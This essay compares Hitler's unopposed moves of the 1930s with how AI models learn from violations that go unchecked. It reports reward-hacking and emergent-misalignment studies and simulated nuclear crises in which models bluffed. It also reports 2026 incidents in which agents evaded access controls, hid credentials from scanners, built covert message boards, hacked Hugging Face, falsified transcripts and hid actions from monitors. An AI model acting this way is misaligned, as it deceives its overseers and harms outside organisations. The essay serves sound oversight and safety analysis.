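Che and colleagues find that an attack can look less threatening to the second victim when it involves heavier losses for the attacker. People assume that an attacker who accepts heavy losses must have an unusually strong reason for wanting this particular target. In the simplest version of the model, where every possible pair of gains is equally likely, the second victim's chance of being attacked next is (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*), where *c* is the attacker's losses in an attack relative to the largest possible gain. If the losses equal a fifth of that gain, the chance is 67 per cent and the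 second victim joins the fight, but if they equal half, the chance falls to 33 per cent and the victim stays out.

The model fits the Rhineland only loosely, because France was the injured party in 1936, not a bystander. It fits Britain better, and also Poland until 1939. Hitler made every move look like a special case. He was garrisoning his own territory, then uniting with German-speaking Austrians, then rescuing the Germans of the Sudetenland. Each claim was believable enough for those who wanted to avoid a war, though some people saw through Hitler early. According to RealClearHistory, the British ambassador in Berlin, Horace Rumbold, warned London in April 1933 that Hitler meant to do what he had written in *Mein Kampf*.

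Hitler had watched Britain and France give way while many of their leaders still thought his demands were limited. The occupation of Prague ended that belief and made his evidence out of date. Until a government stopped believing him, he could not tell whether it was giving way because it expected to satisfy him or because it would never fight, since it would behave the same way in either case. The British guarantee to Poland two weeks after the occupation was a sign that Britain no longer believed him.

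Hitler took some notice of the sign. In May 1939 he told his commanders that they could not expect a repetition of the Czech affair and that there would be war with Poland, though he hoped to keep the Western powers out of it. His pact with the Soviet Union in August removed the only large army that could have helped the Poles directly, which gave him a new reason to think that Britain and France would see no point in fighting. His interpreter, Schmidt, recalled in his memoirs that when he translated the British ultimatum on the morning of 3 September, Hitler sat silent for a while, then turned to Ribbentrop and asked, "What now?"

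## Experiments on AI models that succeed with small violations

When Hitler planned a new move, he could remember how other governments had reacted to the last one. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ordinarily has no such memory. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which its developer adjusts during training and then fixes. If the model breaks a rule while somebody is using it and nobody objects, the weights don't change. The violation can affect later behaviour only if the model's later input includes a record of it or the developer uses that record in further training.

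This could happen in four ways. A training program may reward the violation. An agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, may keep a record of what it did and reread it later. Developers may train a later model on text that describes the event. Or they may test several versions of a model and keep the one with the best results, without noticing that it got them by breaking rules.

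| Route | What carries the lesson | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | The model's weights | Shown for repeating the violation, mixed for wider misconduct |
| Memory of a running agent | Records that the agent reads again | Individual cases in simulated crises, but no measured effect |
| Later training on text | The weights of a later model | Shown with invented documents, not with reports of real events |
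| Developers' choice of models | Which versions survive | Conjecture |

### How a reward makes a violation more frequent

The best evidence concerns reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A program usually does the scoring, for instance by running code the model wrote through a set of tests. A model may earn a high score in a way the designers did not intend, such as writing code that exits before the tests can run. Researchers call this reward hacking. The scoring program is the only check on the model, so if the trick gets a high score, the violation is unopposed.

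In one common training method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each score is compared with the group's average. Suppose one of eight attempts cheats and scores 1, while seven honest attempts fail and score 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. Dividing each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives +2.65 for the cheating attempt and −0.38 for each honest one. Training then makes cheating more likely and the honest attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers. A successful violation therefore has the most influence while it is rare, and once all eight attempts cheat, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing more from the problem.

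This explains why a model repeats a trick that worked, but not why it would go on to break other rules, which is the closer parallel to Hitler's moves after 1936.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), a study by Carson Denison and colleagues from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tested whether a model rewarded for small violations would go on to commit larger ones. An early version of Claude was trained on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. It was then given a task outside its training in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. A version without this training never did so in 100,000 trials. The trained model did so in 45 of 32,768, or about one in 730, and in seven of those it also changed the tests that might have exposed it.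 Training the model to stop flattering users reduced this behavior but did not eliminate it.

The experiment resembles the popular story about Hitler, in which each unopposed step leads to a larger one. But the effect was very small, and the researchers had arranged the steps themselves.

Mia Taylor and colleagues used a simpler method in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They collected more than a thousand examples of harmless cheating on small tasks, such as writing a poor poem that satisfied the grading rule, and trained several models to imitate them. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to cheating, such as fantasizing about setting up a dictatorship. The models only copied examples and were never rewarded for cheating, so the study shows that minor cheating can spread to other behaviour,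 but not that getting away with it causes the spread.

### What the model is told about the violation

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a model on coding tasks from Claude's real training that they knew it could cheat on, and told it about the tricks beforehand, either in its instructions or in extra training documents. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials. Researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to general misconduct "emergent misalignment".

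The researchers then repeated the training, but told the model in its instructions that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of attempts, but the wider misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. They call this technique inoculation prompting.

This result matters for the comparison with the Rhineland because a lack of opposition cannot explain the difference between the two versions of the experiment. The scoring program accepted the trick in both. The wider misconduct seems to have come from succeeding at something the model had reason to treat as forbidden. A likely explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission weakens this association.

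### Attempts to repeat the result

Outside researchers could not check Anthropic's experiment directly because they had neither Claude's weights nor the company's training tasks. Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt it with four openly available models at the UK government's AI Security Institute, as reported in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). All four models learned to cheat when their instructions described the tricks, even though the instructions also asked them not to cheat, but the wider misconduct was much less consistent.

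The table gives the institute's results for three models whose instructions described the tricks, chosen from among the most misaligned runs. It also includes every run in which a model learned to cheat from training documents alone. The overall figure is the average of six tests. In one test, the model could frame a human colleague for a violation to gain influence. In another, it could use blackmail to block a system that would monitor it.

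| Model and source of the tricks | Overall | Framing a colleague | Disrupting the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
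| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The highest overall figure, 12.8 per cent, comes mostly from the test of framing a colleague. That test accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points across the six results behind the figure. This is a serious fault, but it is hardly a general change of character. The smaller Olmo model also became slightly more prone to misconduct when the researchers trained it on tasks it could not cheat on, so cheating may not explain all of its score.

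Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and described the available tricks in its instructions. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up cheating almost every time, and it scored higher on a combined measure of misconduct than in the other runs. When the researchers added to the instructions that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model cheated just as readily but scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat.

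This confirms both parts of Anthropic's finding, but only for one model, one set of tasks and about five runs of each kind. Incorrect tests also give a model more incentive to cheat than most real tasks would, because a correct program fails them.

The UK institute had found no measurable benefit from such permission. Average misconduct was highest in its version that asked the model to hack, but Golechha and colleagues agreed with a reader that these results were too uncertain to mean much. The results are still a reason not to treat permission as a dependable remedy, though they do not refute the Redwood experiment.

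Earlier results from OpenAI were also mixed. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), two OpenAI models that had learned reward hacking did worse on most tests of deception and sabotage of oversight, yet both had misalignment scores of zero on the study's main test. Even whether learning one way of cheating leads to others depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes training models on some ways of cheating and testing them on others. Qwen models cheated more in the new ways only when asked to, while GPT-OSS models did so whether or not they were asked.

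The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) states that recent evidence suggests reward hacking is "highly generalizable". That claim is too strong for wider misconduct, which varies greatly between models and training methods. There is much better evidence that a model rewarded for a trick will use that trick again.

### Correction and concealment

A developer who discovers the problem may try to train it away with examples of good behaviour. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that such training can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of helpful conversations and computer code with undisclosed security flaws. When flawed code made up 20 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When its instructions asked for answers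 written as code, the rate rose to 22.3 per cent. In a separate experiment, they trained models on the flawed code and then on good conversations, and 10,000 good examples did not remove the effect of such cues.

So a model can learn a lesson that it applies only in settings like the one where it learned it. This lesson is narrower than the one Hitler drew from Munich but harder to detect, because a tester who asks ordinary questions would conclude that the model was safe. Penalties can also teach a model to hide its violations instead of refraining from them.

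Permission has the same weakness as correction. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, instructions that resembled the original permission could bring the misconduct back, even if they meant the opposite. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the instruction "You write secure code" had this effect on models trained on insecure code. Permission that mentioned "malice" almost completely prevented the wider misconduct, while permission that mentioned only "evil" worked less well.

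These experiments mostly trained models by imitation. The effect persisted but was weaker when the models learned from their own answers or from examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning has both features, so the danger there may be smaller. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) also reports some progress with a small set of clean examples, which helped models keep the desired behaviour without the undesired one, though they could still produce the undesired behaviour when asked.

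### Learning from accounts of earlier violations

A later model could learn about a violation by training on news reports, research papers and discussions of it. Researchers study this by training models on invented documents that imitate such texts. The UK institute generated about 70,000 documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, without stressing whether cheating was good or bad. The models learned how the tricks worked, but the documents alone mostly did not make them more inclined to use those tricks. In two of the four models, however, the documents increased misconduct on the other tests before any reinforcement learning.

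Jose and Stastny tried to improve Llama's behavior by training it on about 56,000 documents before letting it learn to cheat. The documents presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. Llama seemed convinced, as it spoke well of reward hacking and continued to do so when challenged in a debate. Yet once it had learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher with the documents (0.37 to 0.55 in four runs) than without them (0.25 to 0.36 in five). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five puts the four highest in the group of four.

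The same permission thus worked when given as an instruction during training, but not when the model read about it in documents. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened a link between reward hacking and misconduct that the model had already learned in earlier training. To test whether documents could create a new link, they wrote another 19,000 in which AI systems that cheat also judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents cited consequences much more often to justify its ethical choices. Neither the documents nor the cheating had that effect alone.

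This suggests that published accounts of AI misconduct could influence what a later model learns from its own successful violations. The result may not carry over to real news, however, because invented documents made up half or more of the text in this stage of training, while reports of any real incident would be a tiny fraction of a new model's training data. The experiments also did not compare stories in which a model got away with a violation with stories in which somebody stopped it, which would be the comparison closest to the Rhineland question.

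### Choosing which models to keep

Developers could also spread rule-breaking without any model learning from its own success. They often train several versions of a model and keep those that do best on tests. Suppose that 20 out of 100 versions exploit flaws in the tests and are therefore three times as likely as honest versions to be kept. They would then make up 60 / (60 + 80), or 43 per cent, of the versions kept. If the next generation inherited the habit, a second round of selection would raise the share to 69 per cent.

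Opposition would make a large difference. If developers caught and discarded half of the cheating versions before choosing, the share after one round would be 27 per cent. They would have to catch two-thirds to keep it at 20 per cent. These numbers are invented, and it is conjecture that anything like this happens in practice. It would require that breaking rules raises test scores, that developers usually miss the violations, and that later models inherit the behaviour. The experiments on reward hacking directly support only the first of these conditions.

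### Bluff and retreat in simulated nuclear crises

An AI agent can learn from an opponent's reaction without any change in its weights if it can read what happened earlier. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London studied this kind of learning by having three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three now have newer successors. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

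On every turn, each model announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the software reminded each of what its opponent had recently announced and done.

| Model | Did what it announced | Did much less | Did much more |
|---|---|---|---|
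| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 14.8% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 25.8% | 24.2% |

Gemini bluffed on about a quarter of its turns and Claude on about a tenth, counting a bluff as doing much less than announced. In the middle and upper parts of the scale, Claude often deceived in the opposite way, by doing much more than it had announced, and 60 to 70 per cent of its actions there went beyond its announcements.

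The true rate of bluffing was probably higher. "Much less" means at least 50 points lower on a scale that reaches 1,000 for nuclear war, but all the conventional military options lie between 40 and 100. A model could threaten all-out conventional war, at 100 points, then order only limited air strikes, at 60, and still not count as bluffing.

Payne does not report how often a model escalated after its opponent had backed down, so the effect of a retreat is visible only in individual games. In one game against Claude, GPT-5.2 dropped from a nuclear threat to a milder warning. Claude wrote that this "proves they lack true resolve", pressed on and won. In another, Gemini eased off after Claude had opened cautiously, and Claude gradually escalated until it won. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained of the three models and lost all four it played against the other two.

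GPT-5.2 won six of the eight games it played with a deadline. In one of these games, Gemini had seen that GPT-5.2's threats had gone further than its actions, and near the end it concluded that the latest nuclear warning was also a bluff, which was much the same mistake Hitler made over Poland. GPT-5.2 then chose a large nuclear attack, which the simulation's rule for random accidents turned into all-out war.

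The game itself encouraged the models to read restraint as weakness, which may partly explain why these cases look like learning from an unopposed success. In the game in which Claude dismissed GPT-5.2's resolve, both leaders read in their instructions that backing down would look weak and lose them allies. Under the rules, the side that escalated further also gained territory, so a cautious player usually lost territory regardless of what its opponent thought of it. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so a "retreat" meant only using less force than before.

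Claude also escalated against a copy of itself, reaching nuclear use by the fourth turn with neither side backing down. Its aggression against GPT-5.2 may therefore have come more from its general style of play than from anything it learned from GPT-5.2's restraint. To test these explanations, a researcher could replay a game from the same point many times, show the model either a retreat or a firm reply, and compare what it does next.

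## AI agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 and how developers responded

In 2026, AI agents at several companies did things that their instructions or access rules forbade. The developers published enough dates to show how quickly anyone noticed and reacted, but nobody can replay a real incident to see what a firmer response would have changed.

### A pause while the damage was small

The mildest case involved an OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal test in which the model entered a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules asked for entries on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions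 on outside access, then posted its entry on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another task, the model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model because of incidents like these. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access and on 20 July reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. OpenAI did not publish the dates of the incidents or of the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how much time passed between them.

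OpenAI quickly withdrew the contest entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The crossing was in this small way a fait accompli, because contestants still knew the method after the entry was withdrawn.

### From a note in May to an attack in July

In a far more serious case, on 12 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note for other agents on an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the service as a message board even though OpenAI meant most of them to work in isolation. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet.

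An OpenAI team noticed an agent doing both around that time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board again. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the agents' test. OpenAI intervened only after heavy agent traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Over the next two days it took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

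On 8 July, agents built a new message board and found another way onto the internet. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit flaws in software. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

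METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest outside account. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that within four hours the agents had found a universal way to cheat. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

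The investigators looked mostly at 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous transcripts, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training, so the account of those weeks comes only from OpenAI.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI wrote as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment OpenAI learned that its own agents were the attackers.

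This time OpenAI responded quickly. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, disclosed its role on 21 July, and by 25 July had halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some other training for two weeks and that its largest planned runs were still on hold (Fortune, 2026). It was also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

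### Crossings that came to light later

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during cybersecurity tests, in some cases as far back as April, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had misconfigured the tests. This weakens the comparison with a deliberate breach, because a model told to attack a practice target may fail to distinguish it from a real one.

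At the end of August, Anthropic wrote that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It then found a fourth case, which Muncaster (2026) reported on 10 September in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

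In June an OpenAI agent bypassed controls on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. When the case became public in September, there was no sign that the agent had reached patient records (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files*, 2026). OpenAI had begun a broad review of its models' activity after the Hugging Face attack. By late October it had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

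### The September pause and its end

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

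During the pause, OpenAI told teams of agents to try to break out of its research environment. The agents reached the live internet and found ways to communicate between supposedly separate tasks, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It now trains its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages with no live connection, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

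Outside confirmation is limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, in response to internal tests. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in those tests.

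Incidents have continued. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three in October, in which agents probed Epoch AI's site and impersonated its staff during another organization's safety tests. The agents did not obtain private data.

### Which crossings went unanswered

| Crossing | Date | When it came to light | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI message board | 12 May | Seen by a team in late May | 5 July | 54 days |
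| Internet access by OpenAI agents | 26 May | Seen by a team in late May | 5–6 July | About 40 days |
| Claude models in three organizations | From April | Disclosed on 30 July | Halted tests, by the end of August | At least three months to disclosure |
| Medicare portal | June | Reported in September | Part of a wider review of agents' activity | At least two months to publication |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Linked to OpenAI on 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
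| OpenAI training incident | 20 September | 20 September | 11-day pause | Less than a day, on the published dates |

Developers' responses were delayed for different reasons. If nobody has noticed agents exceeding their limits, the delay is little evidence of whether the developer is willing to act. The message board is the clearest case of people seeing agents exceed their limits and letting them continue, so it is the closest to the French position after 7 March 1936.

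Even there, much of the delay came from information not reaching the right people. The leaders who handled the crash in July did not know how important the message board was, although another team had seen it in use in May. The decision of 27 June is harder to excuse, because by then responders had connected the alert to the message board. OpenAI's two accounts, both published on 26 August, differ slightly about the blame. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says they "should have".

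### Did the delay change what the agents did later?

The best evidence that it did comes from the agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July. According to OpenAI, they ran on a model that had been in training while the first board and the internet route were open. OpenAI had wiped the first board by then, so the agents could not read the old notes. If the earlier experience helped them, it must have done so through the model's weights.

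Training could have had this effect by rewarding successful violations, as in the reward hacking experiments. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one of the model's training runs. The overall frequency of improvised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks training reinforced this behaviour and "likely" made the idea of a message board more obvious to the model.

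The late response may have contributed to the later behaviour. If OpenAI had closed the board in May, the model could not have practised using it in June. But the evidence doesn't prove this, because the agents might have had the same idea anyway. METR found that agents stuck on their tasks were looking for ways to cheat when they noticed traces of other agents on the shared service. The first such agents in May thought of leaving notes without any earlier success to learn from.

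Task difficulty clearly mattered. The 198 tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of ExploitGym but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the new board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that worked longer on a task were also more likely to join the board. An equally persistent model given the same impossible tasks might have behaved similarly without the weeks of unopposed practice. To find out, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, closing the unauthorized channels early in one run and leaving them open in the other.

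The delay also had an effect that did not depend on learning. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier unopposed crossing helped them much as the new fortifications in the Rhineland helped Hitler, regardless of what he had learned about France.

OpenAI responded on 5 and 6 July, before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but its response did not prevent the attack. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about but ran the same model on the same impossible tasks, and the agents found new routes within three days.

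### How far the comparison with France holds

Hitler chose the date of his march by judging how France and Britain would react. The closest parallel in OpenAI's and METR's accounts is the agents' study of the scorer, the program that graded their work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and some tried to find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted an answer. The scorer could affect their scores but could not send anyone to stop them. Neither account shows the agents testing their developer's resolve.

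METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, to make cheating look like honest work. Like a bluff, this exaggerates what an agent has achieved. But Hitler's bluff was meant to deter the other side from acting, and OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to thwart human reviewers.

Some agents recognized that they were exceeding their limits. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Another paused before running code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when a different agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. It is therefore hard to treat the agents as a single opponent whose members all had the same resolve.

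A developer also has far more power over its models than France had over Germany. It can stop a run, restrict access to the weights and retrain a model, although agents may already have left copies of credentials or other material elsewhere. In the French cabinet's calculation, the harm from marching was *m* + *pF*, where *pF* allowed for German resistance. A developer that stops its own test faces almost no equivalent of *F*, so it mainly has to weigh *m*, here the harm from stopping, against the harm it might prevent.

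The cost of responding can still be high. OpenAI wrote that its response to the Hugging Face attack came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". But a developer can also respond on a small scale, which the French army could not do because it had no force ready for a small operation. OpenAI could have stopped a single test on 27 June. By August it was holding back its largest training runs.

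Suppose that an agent's crossing of a limit has probability *q* of leading to an incident that does harm *H*, and that stopping the activity would prevent the incident but cause a loss *m*, measured in the same units. The developer should stop when *q* is greater than *m* / *H*. In an invented example, an incident does 500 units of harm, stopping one test causes a loss of 1 unit, and pausing all advanced training causes a loss of 100. The developer should stop the test if the chance of an incident is above 0.2 per cent, but pause all advanced training only if it is above 20 per cent.

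French intelligence overestimated the German force, whereas OpenAI's responders underestimated the message board. They treated it as a problem with one service, when it was also a sign that isolated agents had learned to work together. With more information, the French would have seen less danger in acting, and OpenAI would have seen more need to act quickly.

### Responding early without assuming a lesson

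IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. Developers have strong reasons to act on such signs even if models learn nothing from getting away with a violation. An early response takes fewer resources and leaves agents less time to collect credentials or share discoveries. If the activity is part of training, an early response also keeps the violation from being rewarded further.

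False alarms are the main argument on the other side. At the 0.2 per cent threshold in the example, 499 out of 500 stopped tests would have been harmless. Staff who have investigated hundreds of harmless alerts may reasonably expect the next one to be harmless, and people will be tempted to ignore a rule that constantly stops their work. When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it had to keep adjusting the safeguards to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

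OpenAI has since connected its alerts to monitors that read models' written reasoning. For the most severe alerts, responders are now supposed to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule sets in advance what responders should do when they are unsure, whereas the Locarno powers in 1936 could still argue about whether a breach was "flagrant" after it had happened. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after using knowledge of the attack to improve the monitors.

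It is much less safe to conclude from the incidents of 2026 that models grew bolder because nobody stopped them. The models were also becoming more capable, which could make later ones look bolder even if they were no more willing to break rules. The long-running model, for example, found a way onto GitHub where earlier ones had given up. Developers were also searching harder after July, so some of the apparent increase must come from finding older cases.

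A count of known incidents also leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. One of the few available rates comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8 per cent, according to Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*. This figure is second-hand and covers only one set of tests, and it does not show whether earlier successes had made the agents more likely to act this way.

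The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the setting. OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tests without the safeguards it gives customers. When it later added the instructions and software used in its products, the models' tendency to attack outside systems in a similar test could fall more than a hundredfold. If a model had learned that nobody would stop it, these additions should not have changed its behaviour so much, unless it had learned this only for certain settings. The experiments on hidden misconduct show that this is possible, so good behaviour under the new instructions does not prove that training had no lasting effect.

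Developers therefore also need to change what training rewards. OpenAI says it is expanding the use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. With such graders, an agent that can't find a file it needs can earn a good score by reporting the problem.
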